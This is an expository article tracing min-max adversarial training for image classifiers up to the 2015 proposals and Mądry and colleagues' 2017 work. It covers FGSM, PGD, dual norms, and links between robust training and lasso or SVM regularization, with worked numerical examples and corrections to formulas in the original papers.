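# Adversarial training as robust optimization before 2017: the min-max proposals of 2015

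## What is min-max training, and what are its parts?

Adversarial training trains machine-learning models, mostly neural networks, so that small deliberate changes to an input do not change the model's answer. Its min-max form has two nested parts. The inner part finds, for each training input, the allowed change that most increases the model's error. The outer part chooses the model's weights to keep the error low even under these worst changes. Such problems belong to robust optimization, a branch of mathematics that seeks solutions that hold up under any inaccuracy in the data within a stated limit.

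Three groups proposed this form for neural networks in November 2015: Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, and Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*. It became standard practice only after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) published essentially the same objective in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* in June 2017.

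### A classifier and its weak spot

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. In this literature the input is nearly always an image. Most of these papers use MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. Each image $x$ is a vector of 784 numbers, one per pixel, usually between 0 and 1, and its label $y$ is one of the ten digits. A neural network computes a probability for each label from $x$ and predicts the most probable one. The result depends on the network's weights $\theta$, which are adjustable numbers.

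The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the network does on one example. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. Cross-entropy is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.69 when it is 0.5, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Ordinary training lowers the total loss over the training set by computing its gradient with respect to the weights and moving the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes this gradient, can also compute the gradient with respect to the input. Most of the attacks discussed below need only this input gradient, which for an MNIST image is a list of 784 slopes, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel brightens.

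An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported such inputs for deep networks, and named them, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They picked a wrong label and used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimization routine, to search for the smallest change that would make the network choose it while keeping every pixel in its valid range. The search succeeded for every network and every image they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

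On MNIST, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable to a person, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. The direction of a change mattered far more than its size here, which is a good reason to train against the worst small change rather than an average one.

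### How to measure a small change

Write $\delta$ for the change to an input, or perturbation. A norm is a rule for measuring its size, and three norms recur:

- the $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates;
- the $\ell_\infty$ norm (or max norm) is the largest absolute value of any coordinate;
- the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute values.

A norm ball is the set of all points within a given distance of a centre. In two dimensions it is a disc for $\ell_2$, a square for $\ell_\infty$ and a diamond for $\ell_1$. The radius is the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change the adversary may make. The ball around a training input is its uncertainty set, the set of perturbed inputs for which the solution must hold.

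A budget is meaningful only with a stated norm. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 lets every pixel of an MNIST image change by 0.1 at once, and such a change has an $\ell_2$ length of 2.8 and an $\ell_1$ length of 78.4. These norms are only proxies for whether the image still looks the same to a person. Mądry and colleagues concede this and leave better measures of visual similarity to later research.

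### The objective

With these pieces the min-max objective for $m$ training examples is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i).$$

The inner maximization attacks the current network by holding the weights fixed and searching the ball around $x_i$ for the perturbation with the highest loss. Each example gets its own perturbation but keeps its label $y_i$, on the assumption that such a small change cannot alter what the image shows. The outer minimization then chooses the weights that minimize the sum of these worst losses.

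In practice a program alternates between the two. It takes a small batch of images, finds a perturbation for each against the current weights, updates the weights on the perturbed images, and moves on to the next batch. It must recompute the perturbations each time because the worst perturbation for the old weights may be harmless to the new ones.

A low value of this objective is better evidence of robustness than success against a particular attack. If the inner maximum for some image is below 0.69, the correct label has more than half of the probability everywhere in the ball, so no allowed perturbation can fool the network on that image. Mądry and colleagues base much of their argument for the formulation on this guarantee, but it holds only for the true maximum. As a function of $\delta$, the loss of a neural network can have many separate peaks, and a search that stops on a low one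 underestimates the maximum, so its result doesn't prove that the network is robust.

The 2015 papers write the objective in different letters, and some of the letters collide.

| Quantity | Here | Huang and colleagues | Shaham and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | $\theta$ | implicit in the network function $g$ | $\theta$ | $\theta$ |
| Loss | $L$ | $\ell$ | $J$ | $\mathcal{L}$ |
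| Perturbation | $\delta$ | $r$ | $\Delta$ | $\epsilon$ |
| Budget | $\varepsilon$ | $c$ | $r$ | $\sigma$ |

$r$ is a perturbation in one paper and a radius in another, and Lyu and colleagues use epsilon for the perturbation itself rather than its limit. Shaham and colleagues allow any uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}_i$ around $x_i$ and offer norm balls as examples. Lyu and colleagues write the problem for a single input and leave the label out of the notation. The 2017 paper uses $\theta$, $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ as here, but averages over the data distribution, whereas the formula above sums over a training set.

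### The best small step

The inner maximization is hard because the loss is such a complicated function of the perturbation. Linearization replaces the loss near $x$ by its value there plus its slope times the perturbation:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \langle \nabla_x L, \delta \rangle.$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ is the input gradient, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The first term does not depend on $\delta$, so we only need to make the inner product as large as the budget allows, and this problem has an exact solution. Shaham and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues linearize the loss in this way. Huang and colleagues instead linearize the network's output probabilities, which gives the same directions for the usual losses.

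For a two-pixel image with input gradient $(3, -4)$ and a budget of 0.1, a perturbation $(a, b)$ changes the linearized loss by $3a - 4b$.

Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the best choice is to go straight along the gradient. The gradient has length 5, so a step of length 0.1 in its direction is $(0.06, -0.08)$, and the gain is $0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, each pixel can move by the full 0.1 in whichever direction raises the loss, which gives $(0.1, -0.1)$ and a gain of 0.7. Under the $\ell_1$ norm, the two pixels share a total change of 0.1. A unit of change raises the loss by 3 on the first pixel and by 4 on the second, so the whole change should go to the second, which gives $(0, -0.1)$ and a gain of 0.4.

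The three gains are the budget times 5, 7 and 4, and these numbers are themselves norms of the gradient: its $\ell_2$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norm respectively. The general rule uses the dual norm. The dual norm of a vector $u$ is the largest inner product that $u$ can have with any vector of norm at most 1,

$$\|u\|_* = \max_{\|v\| \le 1} \langle u, v \rangle,$$

so the best linear gain within a budget $\varepsilon$ is always $\varepsilon \|\nabla_x L\|_*$. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, while $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ are duals of each other.

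The $\ell_1$ formulas printed in 2015 need their signs checked before use. Huang and colleagues put the whole budget on the coordinate of largest magnitude but leave out its sign, which in the example would give $(0, 0.1)$ and lower the loss by 0.4. The final $\ell_1$ formula of Lyu and colleagues picks the largest entry without taking absolute values, which would select the first pixel and raise the loss by only 0.3. Their general formula, a few lines earlier, includes both the sign and the absolute value, so the omission looks like a slip in writing out the special case.

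These gains are small with two pixels, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that they grow with the dimension of the input, even though no single pixel moves further. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the gain is $\varepsilon$ times the number of coordinates times the average size of a slope. If the 784 slopes of an MNIST image average 0.05 in size, a budget of 0.1 yields a linear gain of about 3.9. A cross-entropy increase of that size takes the correct label from near certainty to a probability of about 2%.

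### One step or many

The $\ell_\infty$ solution is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in December 2014. It moves every coordinate of the input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

In the example this is the step $(0.1, -0.1)$. FGSM needs one gradient computation, where the L-BFGS search needed a whole optimization run for each image. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.007, about the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier. FGSM finds the exact worst case for a linear model such as logistic regression, but for a deep network it gives only an estimate based on the slope at one point.

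Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes the same kind of move in smaller steps, and looks at the slope again after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left( x^{t} + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)) \right).$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than the budget, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, this only requires clipping each coordinate to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The method is called "descent" because it increases the loss by descending on the loss's negative. Mądry and colleagues often started it from random points inside the ball.

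Suppose PGD starts at the two-pixel image itself with $\alpha = 0.04$. If the slopes keep their signs, the perturbation goes to $(0.04, -0.04)$, then to $(0.08, -0.08)$, then to $(0.12, -0.12)$, which the projection cuts back to $(0.1, -0.1)$. PGD has used three gradient computations to reach the point that FGSM reached with one. Now suppose the loss peaks along the first pixel at a change of 0.02 and falls after that. PGD steps back when the slope reverses and then moves back and forth around the peak, while FGSM overshoots to 0.1. The two methods reach different points only if the loss bends within the budget. How much this difference matters in training became an important empirical question.

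### Why "saddle point" is a loose name

Mądry and colleagues call the min-max objective a "saddle point problem". Strictly, a saddle point is a pair of weights $\theta^*$ and perturbations $\delta^*$ that satisfies two inequalities at once. With the data left out of the notation, they are

$$L(\theta^*, \delta) \le L(\theta^*, \delta^*) \le L(\theta, \delta^*)$$

for all weights $\theta$ and all allowed perturbations $\delta$. The left-hand inequality requires $\delta^*$ to be the worst perturbation for $\theta^*$, and a min-max solution satisfies it too. The right-hand one requires that no other weights would do better against those same perturbations. Min-max training does not ask for this. It compares $\theta^*$ with other weights only after the adversary has found new worst perturbations for them.

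Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, explain the difference by the order in which the players move. A saddle point is a Nash equilibrium, the natural solution when the players choose without seeing each other's choices. In adversarial training, the classifier moves first and the adversary responds. The paper's example of a function without a saddle point is $\sin(x+y)$, where one player picks $x$ to minimize it and the other picks $y$ to maximize it. For any $x$, the second player can choose a $y$ that makes the value 1, so the min-max value is 1 and every $x$ attains it. But if that $y$ were then fixed, the first player could change $x$ to lower the value to −1.

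Likewise, a classifier can look far more robust against a fixed set of adversarial examples than it is. In an example from *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021), half of the data lies at 0 with the label −1, a quarter each lies at −1 and 1 with the label +1, and the adversary can move any point by up to 1. The learner chooses between a classifier that answers +1 only to the left of −½ and one that answers +1 only to the right of ½. If the adversary commits to moving the points at 0 to the right and all the others to 0, the first classifier errs on just half of the data. If the adversary can respond to that classifier, it moves the points at 0 to the left instead, and the error rises to 100%.

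A saddle point exists in some cases. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) proves that one exists for one game with linear classifiers, and Meunier and colleagues show that the two sides can get arbitrarily close to an equilibrium when both may randomize. Neither result covers a single deep network with fixed weights, so "min-max" is a safer term than "saddle point".

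Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples in December 2013, and Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM in December 2014. The three min-max proposals followed in November 2015, and Mądry and colleagues published theirs in June 2017.

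## Where did the idea stand before November 2015?

Statisticians judged decisions by their worst case long before anyone trained a neural network that way. In 1945 Abraham Wald published a theory of decision rules that minimize the maximum risk, where the risk of a rule is its expected loss in one possible state of the world. Suppose there are two possible states. One rule has risks of 1 and 7 in them, and another has risks of 4 and 5. The first rule has the lower average risk, but Wald's criterion selects the second because its maximum risk is 5 rather than 7. Wald compared the problem to a game in which Nature picks the state. In adversarial training, the opponent picks a perturbation of each input.

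Robust optimization applies the same criterion to problems with inaccurate data. Its standard textbook, *Robust Optimization* by Aharon Ben-Tal, Laurent El Ghaoui and Arkadi Nemirovski, appeared in 2009. Much of the field's work is finding uncertainty sets for which the inner maximization has a formula, so that an ordinary solver can solve the remaining minimization.

Machine-learning researchers had taken up robust optimization by the early 2000s. In 2006 Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis trained linear classifiers to withstand the deletion of a fixed number of input features, whichever ones were deleted, as when a spammer leaves telltale words out of a message. The worst deletion for a linear classifier is easy to find because it removes the features that contribute most to the correct answer. The worst combination of small changes to every feature can also be calculated exactly.

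### The exact worst case for a linear classifier

A linear classifier for two classes computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ and outputs +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. If the true label $y$ is +1 or −1, the margin $y(w \cdot x + b)$ is positive exactly when the output is correct. The usual losses, such as the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-\text{margin}})$, fall as the margin grows, so the adversary maximizes the loss by making the margin as small as possible.

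A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $y\, w \cdot \delta$. A norm ball contains $-\delta$ whenever it contains $\delta$, so the label makes no difference to how far the margin can fall. The largest fall is the largest inner product of $w$ with any allowed perturbation, which is the budget times the dual norm of the weights:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(y(w \cdot (x+\delta) + b)\big) = \ell\big(y(w \cdot x + b) - \varepsilon \|w\|_*\big)$$

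for any decreasing loss $\ell$. This is exact for a budget of any size. The inner maximization has disappeared, and the training problem is an ordinary minimization over $w$ and $b$.

A linear classifier with weights $(3, -4)$ and $b = 0$ gives the two-pixel image $(0.6, 0.2)$, labeled +1, a margin of $1.8 - 0.8 = 1$ and a logistic loss of 0.313. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, the worst image is $(0.5, 0.3)$. The $\ell_1$ norm of the weights is 7, so the margin falls by $0.1 \times 7 = 0.7$ to 0.3, and the loss rises to 0.554. Under an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1, the worst-case margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.474.

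Linearizing the logistic loss itself gives the right perturbation here but underestimates the resulting loss, because the logistic loss gets steeper as the margin falls. Under the $\ell_\infty$ budget, the estimate using the slope at the original image is about 0.50.

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the $\ell_\infty$ case in 2014 and tried it on a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on images perturbed with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. Their printed training loss multiplies the $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ term by the label, which it should not, so the loss is right only for examples with the label +1. For an example with the label −1 and margin 1, the printed formula with the weights above would lower the loss from 0.313 to 0.168, although the adversary's perturbation should raise it.

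### When robustness equals regularization

The dual norm of the weights is familiar from regularization, which statisticians use against overfitting by adding a penalty on the size of the weights to the loss. The lasso penalizes the $\ell_1$ norm of the coefficients in a linear regression and tends to set many of them to exactly zero. Ridge regression penalizes the squared $\ell_2$ norm. In some cases the penalized problem is the same as a worst-case problem.

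Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, proved this for the lasso. Let $X$ be a data matrix with one row per example and one column per feature, $t$ the vector of target values, and $\beta$ the coefficients. The adversary adds a vector $\delta_j$ to each column $j$, with an $\ell_2$ length of at most $c_j$. Then

$$\min_\beta \; \max_{\|\delta_j\|_2 \le c_j} \big\| t - (X + \Delta)\beta \big\|_2 \;=\; \min_\beta \; \Big\{ \|t - X\beta\|_2 + \sum_j c_j |\beta_j| \Big\},$$

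where $\Delta$ is the matrix with columns $\delta_j$. The two sides agree for every $\beta$, so they also have the same solutions.

The proof takes two steps. By the triangle inequality, perturbing column $j$ can lengthen the residual vector $t - X\beta$ by at most $c_j|\beta_j|$. The adversary reaches this limit for all columns at once by pointing every $\delta_j$ along the residual vector, with the sign that makes it longer. For example, suppose a model has one coefficient, equal to 2, and its residuals on two data points are 3 and 4, so the residual vector has length 5. With a budget of 0.5, the adversary can change the column by $(-0.3, -0.4)$. The residuals become 3.6 and 4.8, and the length becomes $5 + 0.5 \times 2 = 6$.

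The usual lasso squares the residual norm, but this only changes which penalty coefficient corresponds to a given solution. With equal budgets and normalized features, the right-hand side is therefore the lasso. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) includes this result as a theorem.

The adversary here has one budget per feature, which it can distribute over the whole data set, and it makes the largest changes to the examples that the model already fits worst. Adversarial training gives each example its own budget. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) discuss this difference for classifiers in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*.

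A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier trained on the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - \text{margin})$, plus a penalty on the norm of the weights. Suppose an adversary may perturb all the examples, but the norms of its perturbations must add up to at most $c$. If no linear classifier gets every training example right, the worst total hinge loss equals the ordinary total plus $c\|w\|_*$. This is because, whatever the weights, some example is on the wrong side, where the hinge loss rises by as much as the margin falls. Using all of $c$ on that example raises the total by $c\|w\|_*$, and splitting it among several examples cannot raise the total further. The equality can fail when a classifier gets every example right. For example, if every margin is 2 and the adversary can lower a margin by at most 0.5, the worst hinge loss is still zero, but the norm penalty adds 0.5.

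Xu and colleagues criticize earlier robust classifiers for giving each example a separate budget. When $m$ examples share a total budget of $c$, any one of them could use all of it, so separate budgets that cover the same perturbations must allow $c$ for each example, or $mc$ in total. This can make the penalty $m$ times as large, which they call overly conservative. The objection is reasonable if the perturbations are measurement noise, which is unlikely to hit every example in its worst direction at once. It is much weaker if an attacker can alter every input the classifier will ever receive. The 2015 min-max proposals all use separate budgets, so whether they are too conservative depends on whether they are meant to protect against noise or an attacker.

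### Logistic regression against an adversary

With separate budgets and the logistic loss, adversarial training is close to a norm penalty but not equal to one. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that adversarial training subtracts $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ from the margin inside the loss, whereas weight decay, the neural-network term for such penalties, adds it to the loss. The adversarial penalty therefore shrinks on examples that the model classifies with confidence. In the two-pixel example, $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ is 0.7. If the margin is 10, the adversary lowers it to 9.3 and the logistic loss rises by less than 0.0001, while an $\ell_1$ penalty with the same coefficient would still add 0.7.

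Their experiments with deep networks fit this account. Adversarial training with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ worked well on MNIST, but $\ell_1$ weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network with more than 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients let training succeed but brought no benefit. They also warn that adversarial training only worsens the fit of a model that is too simple for the data.

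Huang and colleagues work out the logistic case in an appendix to their November 2015 paper. The loss at the start of the appendix, $-\log(1 + e^{-z})$, has the wrong sign. It increases with the margin $z$, so an adversary maximizing it would help the classifier. The proofs that follow require a decreasing loss and use $\log(1 + e^{-z})$.

Their first result is that the min-max problem remains convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph, which makes any local minimum a global one. The adversary lowers the margin to $y\,w \cdot x - c\|w\|_*$, which is a concave function of the weights (its negative is convex), and a decreasing convex loss of a concave function is convex. A shorter argument is that the logistic loss is convex in the weights for any fixed perturbation, and the maximum of convex functions is convex.

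The penalty by itself, however, is not convex. Huang and colleagues define it as the worst-case loss minus the ordinary loss, and give an example with one weight, $x = y = 1$ and $c = 0.5$. For $w \ge 0$ it is

$$R(w) = \log(1 + e^{-0.5w}) - \log(1 + e^{-w}),$$

which is about 0.16 at $w = 1$, 0.19 at $w = 2$ and 0.007 at $w = 10$. A convex function cannot rise and then fall again. The paper prints this formula for all $w$, but for negative weights the first exponent should be $-1.5w$, since the dual norm is then $-w$. At $w = -2$ the printed version gives −0.81, which is impossible for a penalty defined as a maximum minus one of the values it ranges over. The correct value is 0.92, nearly five times the penalty at $w = 2$. The penalty falls mostly on examples that the model gets wrong, and there it approaches the full norm penalty $c\|w\|_*$.

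The last result concerns data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. Ordinary logistic regression has no solution on such data, because scaling up separating weights always lowers the loss. Huang and colleagues show that the adversary prevents this if the gap between the classes is narrower than $2c$, since the perturbed classes then overlap and very large weights raise the loss.

Two one-pixel examples show how this works. Both have the label +1, their inputs are 0.2 and 2, and the model has one weight and no offset. Without an adversary, the weight grows without limit. With $c = 0.5$, the adversary can move the first input to −0.3, and the loss is lowest at a weight of about 1.33. With $c = 0.1$, both inputs stay positive whatever the adversary does, and the weight again grows without limit. Weight decay keeps the weights finite for any positive coefficient, which is why Huang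 and colleagues call the adversary a weaker regularizer.

### Linear regression does have an exact solution

Lyu and colleagues justify linearization by claiming that an exact solution is hard to find even for linear regression. In that case, the worst perturbation maximizes $\|t - \Theta(x + \delta)\|$, where $\Theta$ is a matrix of weights. This function is convex in $\delta$, and maximizing a convex function is hard in general. They add that the linear approximation does not help either, because it makes the minimization over the weights non-convex.

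For a model with a single output, the exact solution takes one line. The residual is then one number, $t - \theta \cdot x$, and the adversary can increase its size by exactly $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, start from this fact. The worst squared error on an example is

$$\big(|t - \theta \cdot x| + \varepsilon \|\theta\|_*\big)^2,$$

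and it is convex in the weights, since it is the square of a convex function that is never negative.

With several outputs, the adversary's problem of maximizing the squared error over an $\ell_\infty$ ball is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The worst-case loss is still convex in $\Theta$, again because it is a maximum of convex functions. The claim of Lyu and colleagues therefore holds for the inner problem with many outputs, but the exact outer problem is convex in every case.

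The non-convexity they mention can come from the approximation. Expanding the square above gives three terms: the squared residual, $2\varepsilon$ times the product of the residual's size and $\|\theta\|_*$, and $\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2$. Linearizing the squared error keeps the first two and drops the last. Suppose there is one example with $x = t = 1$, and the budget is 1, chosen large to make the effect obvious. The exact worst-case loss equals 1 for every weight between 0 and 1. The linearized loss there is $1 - \theta^2$, which is not convex and falls to zero at $\theta = 1$. At that weight the model fits the clean example perfectly, so the input gradient and the linear penalty are both zero, but the adversary can still move the input to 0 and cause an error of 1.

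Ribeiro and colleagues use the exact formula to compare adversarial training with older methods. On records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, the coefficients from $\ell_\infty$ training are almost indistinguishable from those of the lasso as the budget varies, and many are exactly zero. Training with an $\ell_2$ budget resembles ridge regression, except that a large enough budget makes every coefficient exactly zero, while ridge regression only shrinks them toward zero.

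When a model has more parameters than data points, as large neural networks often do, many choices of weights fit the training data perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, up to a threshold budget, adversarial training selects the perfect fit whose weights have the smallest dual norm. Below the threshold, raising the budget changes nothing, and the model still fits any noise in the data exactly. The one-example case above also has a threshold, at 1. The best weight is 1 for any smaller budget and 0 for any larger one.

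Fitting the data perfectly does not by itself make such a model fragile. The authors bound the extra error that an attack can cause on new data. This bound depends on the threshold budget, which, with 60 data points, grew as they added features. But the protection depends on the norm. If the weights have the smallest $\ell_2$ norm and the attacker uses an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the bound grows with the square root of the number of features.

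### Deep networks: half of the loss on perturbed images

None of these formulas carries over to a deep network, where the worst perturbation depends on the input in a complicated way. Szegedy and colleagues had already trained a network on a mixture of clean and adversarial images in 2013, with some regularizing effect, but their L-BFGS search was too slow for extensive experiments. The one-step FGSM attack removed this obstacle. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of two losses,

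$$\alpha L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L\big(\theta,\, x + \varepsilon \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\, y\big),$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$, and recomputed the perturbations as the weights changed. One half was their first guess for $\alpha$, and they did not try others.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy wanted better accuracy on clean images as well as robustness. Their networks used maxout units, which output the largest of several linear functions, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. On MNIST, adversarial training lowered the test error of such a network from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 images. They then enlarged the layers from 240 to 1,600 units. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted and had an error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, its error averaged 0.782% over five runs. This was the best published result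 for methods that ignore how the pixels are arranged, though it was not statistically different from an earlier 0.79%.

The gain in robustness was far larger. The error rate on FGSM images with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. A network trained only with random noise, which moved every pixel up or down by $\varepsilon$, still misclassified 86.2% of the FGSM images. When the adversarially trained network made a mistake, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 81.4%. All of these figures come from the one-step attack that the adversarial training used.

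Goodfellow and colleagues also state the min-max idea in words. They describe the procedure as a way to keep the error low under an adversary's most damaging changes to the data, and compare it to learning to play a game against that adversary. They also say it minimizes an upper bound on the expected loss under random noise held to the same limits as the adversary's changes.

These remarks are exactly true of the perturbed half of the loss for logistic regression, where FGSM finds the worst case. For a deep network, one FGSM step may miss the worst case, and then the bound can fail. The other half of the objective has no adversary. The paper does not state a min-max problem for deep networks or analyze how well one step solves it.

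### A penalty that needs no labels

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, changed what the adversary maximizes. They posted the first version in July 2015. Their adversary ignores the true label and looks for the perturbation $r$ that most changes the network's own prediction:

$$\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \; \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(y \mid x, \theta) \,\big\|\, p(y \mid x + r, \theta)\,\big].$$

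KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. If the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a perturbation changes them to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23. Training minimizes the ordinary loss on clean inputs plus a multiple of this maximum.

Linearization fails for this objective because the divergence has zero slope in every direction when there is no perturbation. The two predictions are then identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero. Miyato and colleagues therefore use the curvature. To second order, the worst direction is the one in which the divergence curves upwards most steeply, which is the leading eigenvector of the matrix of second derivatives. They approximate it with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the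 matrix to turn it towards that eigenvector. One multiplication was enough in nearly all of their experiments, and they could do it by backpropagation without computing the matrix.

Linear models show how this penalty compares with the others. For linear regression with Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$, it is exactly $\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_2^2 / 2s^2$, the same form as the ridge penalty. For logistic regression it is approximately

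$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, p(1-p)\, \varepsilon^2 \|\theta\|_2^2,$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of one class. It too fades when the model is confident, but it does so even when the model is confidently wrong, since the label plays no part. In the two-pixel example with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1, it comes to about 0.025. An adversary who knows the label raises the loss by 0.161 with the same budget.

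Miyato and colleagues aimed to reduce overfitting by making the network's predictions smooth around each data point. In one test, they trained small networks on 16 points from two interlocking curves embedded in 100 dimensions. Virtual and ordinary adversarial training both gave much lower test errors than weight decay, dropout or random perturbations.

The penalty needs no labels, so it also applies to unlabelled data, and the method was developed mainly for that use. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) reported the best results then known for learning from partly labelled data on two image collections, SVHN (Street View house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

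### Training on perturbed images alone

The last step before November 2015 came in October, when *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient* (Nøkland, 2015) simplified the method by dropping the loss term for clean images. For each batch, the algorithm computes the input gradient, perturbs the images with an FGSM step, and updates the weights on the perturbed images only. The extra pass to compute the input gradient added roughly 70% to the training time. Although the networks never trained on clean images, their error on the clean versions of the training images still fell to zero.

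On MNIST, with $\varepsilon = 0.08$ and no dropout, a network with two layers of 800 rectified linear units (ReLU) reached a test error of 0.78%. Nøkland compares this with 1.40% for ordinary training, a figure taken from earlier work. On CIFAR-10, the method reduced the error of a convolutional network from 14.50% to 13.62% with one way of preprocessing the images, but increased it from 15.65% to 17.09% with another. Dropout alone reached 12.97% with the first way of preprocessing.

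Nøkland tested robustness with adversarial images made against a different, normally trained network. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, they fooled a second normally trained network 22% of the time and an adversarially trained one 4% of the time. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an attacker with access to the adversarially trained network could have made images specifically to fool it. Nøkland attributes the gain in accuracy to a larger margin. Training a network to classify the perturbed image correctly pushes the decision boundary away from the original, much as training a support vector machine does.

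| | What the perturbation should increase | Loss used for training | MNIST test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues, December 2014 | loss on the true label, one $\ell_\infty$ step | half clean, half perturbed | 0.78% |
| Miyato and colleagues, July 2015 | change in the prediction, $\ell_2$ | clean, plus a divergence penalty | 0.64% |
| Nøkland, October 2015 | loss on the true label, one $\ell_\infty$ step | perturbed only | 0.78% |

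The errors come from networks of different sizes and designs, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Nøkland's loss is the closest of the three to the min-max objective because it uses only perturbed images, and training on those alone would be min-max training if the inner maximization were exact.

Huang and colleagues described all three papers in November 2015. They credited Goodfellow and colleagues with discussing a min-max formulation, mainly for its regularizing effect in logistic regression, and presented the method of Miyato and colleagues as another min-max formulation with a similar purpose. They criticized the training methods of Goodfellow and Nøkland as heuristics, with no analysis showing that the resulting classifiers are robust. Their own training procedure was derived from the min-max problem, for a choice of norms and losses. With the $\ell_\infty$ norm and cross-entropy,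 it is essentially Nøkland's.

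## What did "Learning with a Strong Adversary" propose and find?

Besides faulting earlier work on adversarial training for its lack of analysis, Huang and colleagues objected that it had tested robustness on images made against a different network, one trained on clean data. A test is more convincing if it attacks the network being evaluated. The objection applies to Nøkland's test, but Goodfellow and colleagues had measured their 17.9% error rate by attacking their adversarially trained network directly.

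If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the min-max objective in "Learning with a Strong Adversary" counts the training images that the network misclassifies under some perturbation within the budget. The gradient of this count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient methods need a smooth loss such as cross-entropy instead. The allowed perturbations include zero, so the objective has no separate term for clean images and does not imply the loss used by Goodfellow and colleagues, which gives equal weight to clean and perturbed images.

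*Learning with a Strong Adversary* went through six versions between 10 November 2015 and 16 January 2016. The first, *Learning with Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015), was under review for ICLR 2016, a machine-learning conference. Later versions added the CIFAR-10 experiments, the appendix on logistic regression and the word "strong" in the title. They also changed some of the MNIST results, including the most striking comparison. The paper seems to have remained a preprint, and DBLP, a computer science bibliography, lists it as one.

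### The smallest perturbation that changes the label

Training against the worst case requires a fast way to find bad perturbations, so the paper begins with an attack. The network's last layer is a softmax, which turns its scores for $K$ classes into probabilities $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ that add up to 1. Let $J$ be the correct class, and let $T_j$ be the gradient of $\alpha_j$ with respect to the pixels. Under a linear approximation, a perturbation $\delta$ changes each probability from $\alpha_j$ to $\alpha_j + \langle T_j, \delta \rangle$.

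For a wrong class $j$ to catch up with the correct one, the perturbation must use up the correct class's lead:

$$\langle T_j - T_J,\, \delta \rangle \ge \alpha_J - \alpha_j.$$

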